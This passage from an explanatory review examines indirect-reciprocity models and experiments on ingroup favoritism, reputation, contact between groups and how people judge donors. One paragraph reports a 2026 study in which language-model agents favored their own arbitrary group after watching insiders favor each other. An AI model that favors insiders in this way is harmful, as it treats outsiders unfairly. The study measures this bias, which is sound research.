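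In simulations based on these choices, contributors to the global pool earned 0.3 tokens more per round in the aid stage than contributors to a group pool. They got back 0.2 tokens less from their own contribution, so their overall lead was only about 0.1 tokens, but this was enough to make global cooperation the most profitable strategy.

Contact in 37 percent of encounters is well short of the majority that Schnell and Muthukrishna consider necessary. It is above the formula's 30 percent threshold for two groups with these pools, although participants did not follow the formula's strict rules for giving aid. Donors were also less partisan than in the models. When they met members of their own group, they rewarded global contributors at least as often as local ones, so a few selective outsiders could be enough to favor global contribution. Many more would have been needed if insiders had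 refused to aid global contributors.

The experiment's design leaves some doubts. Aid was worth three times its cost, which makes rewards powerful. There was also no condition without rewards, so the experiment cannot show whether contact raised cooperation or confining people to their group lowered it. If groups were larger or more numerous, a few mobile people might reach too few others to make a difference.

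### What outsiders know about Anna

Contact between groups weakens cooperation in Masuda's model and strengthens it in Gross and colleagues' model. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what an outsider knows about Anna when he decides whether to help her.

In Masuda's model, an outsider who meets Anna sees only the label of her group, the Reds. Her own good label is therefore worth b·r, where r is the share of her meetings that are within her group. More contact between groups lowers r, which brings both full cooperation and favoritism closer to general refusal. In the model of Gross and colleagues, the outsider sees which pool Anna contributed to. Her record brings her b − c in net aid if everyone contributes globally, but r(b − c) if everyone contributes locally. More contact therefore reduces the reward for favoritism but not for full cooperation.

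The payoffs differ too. A Blue gets nothing from a contribution to the Reds' local pool but shares in every contribution to the global one, so Anna's choice affects his payoff even if they never meet. In the donation game, her help benefits one person at a time.

To separate the effect of information from these other differences, suppose that outsiders in Masuda's model know Anna's own label with probability q and otherwise go by the label of the Reds. This extension is an illustration, and it assumes that everyone who knows her label agrees on it. Under full cooperation, a lone refuser now gets help only from outsiders who do not know her, so she earns b(1 − r)(1 − q). Residents earn more if

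b[r + (1 − r)q] > c.

When q = 0, this is Masuda's condition. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.3, full cooperation is unstable at q = 0 but becomes stable once outsiders know the individual in about 5 percent of encounters. At r = 0.1, the threshold is about 26 percent. More contact still weakens an established cooperative population when q is below 1, and it makes no difference when q = 1. Information about individuals can therefore remove the harm from contact, but it does not make contact beneficial.

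Contact becomes an advantage when a population is trying to leave favoritism. Suppose the Reds are closed and condemn members who help outsiders, while all other groups are open. Anna starts to help everybody. Outsiders who know that she helps outsiders help her in return, and the rest refuse because the Reds have a bad label. Helping outsiders costs her (1 − r)c and brings back (1 − r)q·b. Her own group labels her bad after each such act, which costs her r(1 − r)b. She gains if

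r < q − c/b.

If outsiders always know her record, she gains when r is below two thirds. At r = 0.6, for example, she earns 1.28 instead of 1.2. If they know it half of the time, she gains only when r is below one sixth. If they know it a third of the time or less, she does not gain at any level of contact. When the Reds do not mind what she does, she gains if q exceeds c/b, and contact only affects how much.

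Contact, then, helps an individual only if outsiders know enough about her. In Masuda's model, however, outsiders know only group labels, and open groups still earn more than closed ones once more than a third of groups are open. Their lead also grows with contact. Contact can therefore reward a group that opens up together even when outsiders know nothing about its individual members, provided the members hold one another to the decision to open.

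### Knowing the individual is not enough

Contact still does harm in Nakamura and Masuda's model, where each group keeps its own records of individuals and, under stern judging, groups come to disagree about them. The share of encounters in which people help is about (1 + r)/2 under stern judging. Under simple standing, it is about 1 − μ/r, where μ is the rate of mistaken labels. With μ at 1 percent this gives:

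| Within-group share r | Help under stern judging | Help under simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 97% |

At r = 0.3 and b = 3, stern judging cannot keep refusers out either. Individual records make contact safe only if groups share them or use a norm under which disagreements die out. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, the computer showed everybody the same accurate record, so participants could disagree only about which contribution deserved aid.

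Even perfect agreement about reputations may not lead to full cooperation if the norm for judging people is poor. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into small neighborhoods. Neighbors see how a person last acted within the neighborhood, and strangers see her public reputation, on which everyone agrees. Observers use image scoring, which fails to sustain cooperation if people deal only with strangers.

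Adding interactions with neighbors can remove this instability. People who treat each neighbor as that neighbor last treated them, and who help strangers with a good reputation, can resist invasion by both those who help everybody and those who help nobody. This works only if neighborhoods are small and the two kinds of encounter are suitably balanced, so beyond some point more contact with strangers brings the instability back. The result counts against a simple rule that more contact is better whenever strangers know one another's reputations, although the neighborhoods are not rival groups and nobody in the model favors insiders as such.

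Kawakatsu and colleagues also find that when a neighbor's public reputation conflicts with her behavior at home, cooperation is highest if people overlook whichever is unfavorable. Forgiving bad behavior at home tends to matter more than forgiving a bad reputation. A similar conflict arises in Schnell and Muthukrishna's game, where paying into the local pool looks like cooperation to insiders and like defection to everyone else. If donors there forgave this and helped contributors to either pool, groups would have no reason to keep paying into the global one.

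People may also make less use of what they know about outsiders. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports an experiment in which information about the people a cooperator had helped affected the cooperator's reputation more within the group than across its border. If that holds generally, q in the calculations above depends on both what outsiders could find out about Anna and how much of it they take into account, and giving groups access to each other's records would achieve less than the formulas suggest.

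## Do people judge and help as the models assume?

People give more weight to reputation inside their own group, which fits a theory older than Masuda's model. In 1999 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues proposed that people by default assume someone who helps one member of their group can expect help from another. They called this bounded generalized reciprocity. Under this theory, people both expect help from insiders and guard their own reputation more carefully among them.

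Both claims have counterparts in the models. A good label among the Reds benefits Anna only if enough Reds act on it, so her expectations of other Reds matter. In Masuda's model, only fellow members see her personal label, so she has no reason to care what outsiders think of her personally.

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) contrasts Yamagishi's theory with the social identity approach, the usual account in social psychology. Yamagishi's theory explains favoritism mainly by beliefs about what others will do, and the social identity approach mainly by preferences about who should benefit. According to the social identity approach, people come to see their group as part of themselves and want its members to do well, so they would favor insiders even if nobody repaid or noticed the favor.

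In a meta-analysis of experiments, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If cooperation followed a bell curve, someone dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than someone dealing with an outsider in about 59 of 100 random pairings. This is much milder than the favoritism in Masuda's model, where donors always help insiders and help outsiders half of the time or never. But most such experiments last for one or a few decisions, so they measure habits people bring with them rather than a state that a population has settled into.

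### Expecting help from insiders

Experimenters usually test the theory with minimal groups, which they create from a trivial difference so that members share no history. Participants choose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, for example, and then learn that they belong to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group".

Imagawa et al. (2026) describe an early test by Jin and Yamagishi, in which participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own group. Some participants knew that the partner was also aware of the shared membership, while others knew that the partner was not. Participants favored insiders only when the partner was aware. People who simply liked insiders would have favored them in both cases, but people who expected cooperation from insiders had reason to favor them only if the partner recognized them as one.

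In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a person who expects cooperation still earns more by refusing. Yamagishi's theory therefore also has to assume that people play with insiders as if mutual cooperation were the best outcome for each of them. Imagawa et al. avoided this assumption by using the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player. Each player chose A or B. If both chose A, each received 200 yen. A player who chose B received 100 yen whatever the other did, and a player who chose A alone received nothing. Choosing A therefore earns more on average than choosing B if the partner is more likely than not to choose A.

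The analysis includes 287 participants recruited online in Japan. Each played once with an insider, once with an outsider and once with a stranger whose group they did not know. Choosing A counts as cooperation.

| Partner | Participants who cooperated | Participants who expected the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 78% | 81% |
| Stranger of unknown group | 71% | 71% |
| Outsider | 66% | 67% |

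Participants who expected more from insiders than from outsiders were much more likely to favor insiders. Imagawa et al. separately measured how much participants cared about the partner's income, and this did not predict favoritism. These results support the first claim and count against the preference account. But participants stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have reported whatever made their choice look sensible.

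The theory does not explain why people treated outsiders worse than strangers. If the group matters only because favors are returned within it, people should treat the two alike, since both are outside it. Imagawa et al. note that experiments have seldom found this difference and that it may be due to chance.

The stag hunt also differs from indirect reciprocity because a player's income depends on what the partner does. In the donation game, the recipient does nothing and the donor's reward comes from third parties. Explaining why Anna would help a Red who cannot help her back therefore requires the theory's second claim as well as the expectation that an insider will cooperate.

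### Guarding one's name among insiders

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, so the giver's choice does not depend on what they expect the partner to do. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, used the game to compare their theory with a version of the social identity account. Participants gave more to insiders than to outsiders only when the recipient also knew the giver's group. A recipient who did not know could not credit the gift to a fellow member, so the gift earned the giver no reputation within the group.

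If reputation is the reason for favoritism, a reminder of being watched should bring favoritism back even when the recipient does not know the giver's group. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010), in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, tested this with a painting of eyes on the participant's computer screen. Participants divided 900 yen and peeled the label with their own group's name off the decision sheet, so they could see that the recipient would not learn it.

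In the first experiment, all 84 students saw the eyes, which came from a Tokyo government crime prevention poster. Of those paired with an insider, 64 percent divided the money equally, compared with 43 percent of those paired with an outsider. In the second experiment, with 142 other students, some saw a green field on the screen instead. Only the students who saw eyes favored insiders.

The evidence from the second experiment is weak. A difference between the two conditions as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The eyes raised the share of students who gave an insider at least half, but had no statistically clear effect on the average amount given to insiders or outsiders. Mifune and colleagues could not tell whether students imagined the eyes as belonging to fellow members. They considered that people might also respond to being watched because they fear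 punishment, but doubted that this happens in groups as artificial as these.

Two studies linked ingroup favoritism to a personality trait, worry about others' disapproval. In Mifune and Yamagishi's *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear* (2015), 92 non-students played a prisoner's dilemma, and those who worried more favored their own group more when both players knew each other's group. Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune's *Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism* found a similar link among 176 people who played hypothetical games.

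Horita and Hamada (2024), in *Revisiting the bounded generalized reciprocity model*, repeated these tests with more people, 394 in a dictator game and 429 in a prisoner's dilemma, and did not find the same results. Participants favored insiders whether or not their partner knew which group they belonged to, and those who feared disapproval did not favor insiders more. This is a serious problem for the theory because hiding the participant's group was the main way to show that favoritism depends on reputation.

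Unexpectedly, participants in the dictator game gave more to outsiders when the outsiders knew which group the money came from. Masuda's group labels might explain this, since someone whose group is visible might be generous to protect its reputation. Horita and Hamada did not test this explanation, and the effect did not appear in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Reputation raises help for outsiders too

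Larger studies confirm that reputation matters but show that it affects behavior toward outsiders as well as insiders. In *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017), participants played the trust game, in which one person can send money, the amount is increased, and the recipient decides how much to return. The experimenters varied the partner's group and whether the participant's reputation was at stake. Participants generally trusted insiders more, and concern for reputation increased trust and cooperation in every society. The study found no support for three theories of why favoritism might differ between societies, based on material security, religiosity and the threat of disease.

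In five experiments with about 2,800 people, Romano et al. (2017) found that participants cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when their reputation was at stake. In four of the experiments, cues that others might gossip about them made participants worry about their reputation, and this worry accounted for the extra cooperation. How strongly participants identified with their group made no difference to how much they cooperated with insiders, which is a problem for the social identity approach as well.

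Conversely, people can show favoritism even when no one is watching. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, 18,411 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own nation, from other nations and of unknown nationality. They favored their compatriots to a similar degree in every nation, both in private and in public.

The second claim is therefore wrong in its simple form. People do protect their reputation, but they do so with outsiders too, and they favor insiders even when nobody is watching. Neither result contradicts indirect reciprocity as an explanation of how favoritism lasts. The models describe which behavior benefits people in the long run, and people may follow a habit that usually benefits them without calculating whether it does in a particular encounter. Still, experimenters cannot assume that favoritism will disappear once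 they hide the decision.

The effect of reputation on help for outsiders is also evidence about the border norm. Under perfect favoritism, the Reds never give Anna a better label for helping a Blue than for refusing one, so making her decision public would not lead her to help the Blue. In the experiments, making decisions public did lead people to help outsiders. Participants seem to have expected approval from someone whose opinion mattered to them. That could be their own group, as under Masuda's full cooperation, or outsiders who learn about individuals, which Masuda's model leaves out.

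### Whose reputation counts when people judge

In Masuda's model, populations in which people help are stable only if observers consider whom the donor helped or refused. Experimenters have long disputed whether people do this, and *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews their work. Milinski and colleagues found that knowing whom a person had refused to help did not change how donors treated that person. In an experiment by Ule and colleagues, where participants had to pay a small fee for this information, those who helped selectively were about twice as likely to rely on the act alone as to consider the recipient as well. In several other experiments, people ignored the recipient's record when the donor had helped but used it when the donor had refused.

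Tateishi and Imada, who wrote the review, suspected that group membership could explain the disagreement, because keeping track of who did what to whom is demanding and people might make the effort only for their own group. They assigned 604 people in Japan to the Klee or Kandinsky group and showed each of them 16 donors. The cases varied in whether the donor and the recipient each belonged to the participant's group, whether the donor helped or refused, and whether the recipient had given in all of the previous five rounds or in none. Participants rated each donor from 0 (bad) to 100 (good).

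When the donor had helped, the recipient's reputation affected the rating more if both people were insiders than if both were outsiders, by 6.03 points (95 percent interval 3.28 to 8.76). The effect was also larger for two insiders than for an insider paired with an outsider. When the donor had refused, the effect did not clearly differ between two insiders and two outsiders (−0.98 points, 95 percent interval −3.78 to 1.74).

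Participants relied more on the recipient's reputation when judging refusals than when judging help. They rated a donor who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than one who refused a bad recipient. They also considered the recipient's reputation when judging outsiders, so the idea that people do this only for insiders is wrong. The table compares the overall pattern with the four familiar norms.

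| Donor's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad | good, slightly less so |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad | neutral |

The participants' norm lies halfway between image scoring and simple standing. Of the norms that sustain full cooperation in Masuda's model, simple standing is the closest to it. Shunning and stern judging, which wins many of the contests in the models, fit badly because participants did not condemn donors who helped a bad recipient.

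### What a neutral verdict would do

In Masuda's model, full cooperation and partial favoritism differ in how observers judge a refusal to help a bad group, and participants neither excused nor condemned refusing a bad recipient. Suppose this neutral verdict means that observers excuse the refusal half of the time. With a 1 percent error rate, Masuda's equation for group labels then gives 0.5 / (0.01 + 0.5), or 98 percent, as the share of groups with a good label, compared with 50 percent under image scoring. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result, but it suggests that excusing half of such refusals is enough to keep groups from taking on each other's bad labels.

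A mixed verdict like the participants' may not be enough to keep donors selective. In an undivided population with b = 3 and c = 1, a donor who meets a bad recipient is certain to get a good label by helping and has an even chance of one by refusing. Helping therefore costs 1 and brings back 1.5 on average, so people who help everybody do better than discriminators. In a divided population at r = 0.6, a good label is worth only 1.8, so helping a bad recipient brings back 0.9 and refusing is better. Such a verdict could therefore support full cooperation in Masuda's model when r lies between one third and two thirds, but not when people meet mostly insiders.

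### Which double standard people apply

A double standard produces perfect favoritism only if it excuses refusing outsiders. Tateishi and Imada instead found a double standard in how people judge donors who help. Participants distinguished more between helping good and bad recipients when the donor and recipient were both insiders. In Masuda's model, simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they judge helping a bad recipient, and they are interchangeable as norms for behavior between insiders. So judging insiders somewhat more strictly for helping bad insiders would not lead to favoritism.

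The refusals compared were between two insiders and between two outsiders, but favoritism depends on how Reds judge a Red who refuses a Blue. In Masuda's basic model, Reds ignore what two Blues do to each other, whereas the participants readily judged such acts. Their judgments fit Nakamura and Masuda's model better, where each group keeps a record of everybody.

Participants' willingness to help also contradicted their own ratings. Asked whether they would give to the donor themselves, they were more willing if the donor had refused a good recipient than a bad one, with odds about three times as high. A discriminator under simple standing or stern judging would do the opposite. Tateishi and Imada had no firm explanation, but they suggest that Japanese participants may dislike people who are too generous, such as a recipient who has given five times in a row, and may therefore have sympathized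 with the donor who refused them.

The answers were hypothetical, so a repetition with real money at stake could give a different result. Participants in an experiment by Swakman and colleagues made actual decisions about helping, and they were more likely to help donors who had refused a bad recipient than donors who had refused a good one. If the reversal were real, it would matter more than the ratings, because in the models a label has an effect only through the help it brings.

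### Punishing on behalf of outsiders

Experiments with groups that have a shared history provide evidence on the judgment that favoritism depends on. In *Parochial altruism in humans* (2006), Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr reported such experiments with indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One person divided money with a second, who had no say, and a third could pay to reduce the first person's income if the division seemed unfair. The experimenters varied which of the three belonged to the same group.

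The third person protected victims from their own group much more than victims from the other group, whichever group the unfair person came from. When the third person and the unfair person belong to the same group and the victim doesn't, this weaker protection is close to the border norm of perfect favoritism, under which the Reds excuse Anna for refusing a Blue. People who made the divisions also expected leniency from a third person in their own group, and they divided unfairly more often when the third person belonged to it.

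But the punishers' judgments only partly fit Masuda's model. In the model, all outsiders judge alike, whereas in Papua New Guinea, how harshly punishers judged depended on whether the victim belonged to their own group. Under such a rule, the Blues would condemn Anna for refusing a Blue, but the Greens would not. A closed group would then lose its good reputation only with the groups it had wronged, and other groups would have no reason to refuse it help.

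The experiment also bears on why an observer would bother to judge, which Masuda's model does not explain. Participants spent their own money to punish unfairness toward someone else. But they did so mainly on behalf of their own group, so their willingness to pay does not provide the policing that full cooperation requires.

Other evidence makes the pattern less certain. According to Mifune and colleagues, an experiment by Shinada, Yamagishi and Ohmura found that norm violators are punished mostly by members of their own group, as Fearon and Laitin's in-group policing requires. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) note that group membership clearly matters when third parties punish, but that results conflict when victims do. Some studies found that victims punish outsiders more harshly, some that they punish insiders more harshly, and some that they punish both equally.

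The results from Japan and Papua New Guinea may differ because the studies used different kinds of groups. Tateishi and Imada warn that minimal groups lack the old feuds, stereotypes and rules that shape relations between real groups. People who have just been grouped by their preference for Klee or Kandinsky have no tradition of overlooking wrongs their group does to the other. If the border norm of perfect favoritism develops within groups over time, experiments with minimal groups are poorly suited to detecting it.

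### When people can see how others treat outsiders

Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed (2023), in *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, varied the information a reputation contained. They placed 1,073 people in online networks and used real groups, supporters of opposing US political parties. In each round, participants could send up to 50 units to each network neighbor, who received double the amount. Every four rounds, they could drop one neighbor and propose a connection to someone new.

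Reputations showed how much a person had given, on average, over the previous three rounds. In one condition, participants saw these averages but not anyone's party. In the other three, they also saw the person's party, and the averages covered giving to all neighbors, only to neighbors from the person's own party, or to each party separately. The averages below are for the first eight rounds and are calculated from Simpson and colleagues' regression.

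| What participants could see | Sent to own party | Sent to other party |
|---|---|---|
| Overall record, party hidden | 41.1 | 41.8 |
| Overall record, party visible | 38.3 | 35.7 |
| Record toward own party only | 37.7 | 32.4 |
| Separate records toward each party | 40.1 | 38.7 |

Participants favored their own party most when reputations ignored how people treated the other party. With separate records, the gap in how they treated the two parties shrank from 5.2 units to 1.4. Part of each gap comes from neighbors repaying each other directly, since participants dealt with the same neighbors repeatedly. Adjusting for this roughly halves the gaps but doesn't change their order.

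Participants with separate records gave more to both parties than those in the other two conditions with visible parties. They also dropped fewer neighbors, and their networks ended up less divided by politics. The social identity approach gave a reason to expect the opposite. People who want their party to come out ahead might use separate records to avoid fellow members who were generous to the other side, much as employers in *Spontaneous Discrimination* avoid whites who deal with black workers.

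The condition in which records covered only giving within one's own party comes closest to a lax border norm, because a person's treatment of outsiders could not affect her reputation. In Masuda's model, outsiders would then receive no help, but participants still sent them almost two thirds of the maximum. The prospect of direct repayment explains some of this. The experiment shows that information about the treatment of outsiders reduces favoritism. But the records resembled image scoring, as they included how much someone gave and not whether the recipient deserved it, so the experiment cannot show whether people excuse a justified refusal across party lines.

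*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen 2026) separates reputation from group labels more sharply by scripting what language-model agents in two arbitrary groups had seen each other do. The agents favored their own group if they had watched its members favor each other, but hardly at all if they had watched everyone share equally. When an insider had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous, 11 of 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the insider.

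### A population that changes from one outcome to the other

No experiment has yet shown a population that had settled into ingroup favoritism moving to full cooperation, or the reverse. Gross and colleagues compared open and closed borders in separate sessions, so their results show that the rules affect the outcome, but not how a population used to one outcome responds when the rules change. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016) followed favoritism over time in minimal groups and studied how inequality between the groups affects it. This is closer to the question, but tracking favoritism under given conditions does not test whether a population can leave a stable state.

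By the end of Simpson and colleagues' experiment, cooperation was high in all four conditions and the gap between the parties had largely disappeared. This is not a clear counterexample, because participants could drop neighbors who gave little. Many connections between the parties had ended, and those that remained were probably between cooperative people. Some of the favoritism had moved from giving into the choice of whom to deal with. The population had also never settled into favoritism, since the gap was an early pattern that disappeared without any change in the rules.

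A direct test could use the same kind of records in a different order. People would first play for many rounds with records that show only how people treat insiders, and with fixed partners so that nobody can escape an uncooperative neighbor. Once help for outsiders had become rare, the experimenters would add records of how people treat outsiders while keeping the payoffs the same. If favoritism persists only because this information is missing, help should rise quickly. If the groups have come to excuse their members for refusing outsiders, the new records should change little until people also judge differently. Running the two phases in the opposite order would show whether full cooperation lasts after the records about outsiders are removed.

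An experiment could test another prediction of Masuda's model. Paying some participants to help outsiders for a while should have no lasting effect if the others still excuse refusals. Rewarding participants for condemning unjustified refusals should have a lasting effect if people both inside and outside the donor's group condemn them. Finding the tipping point for open groups would require more than the two groups that most experiments use, because with two groups the share of open ones can only be none, half or all.
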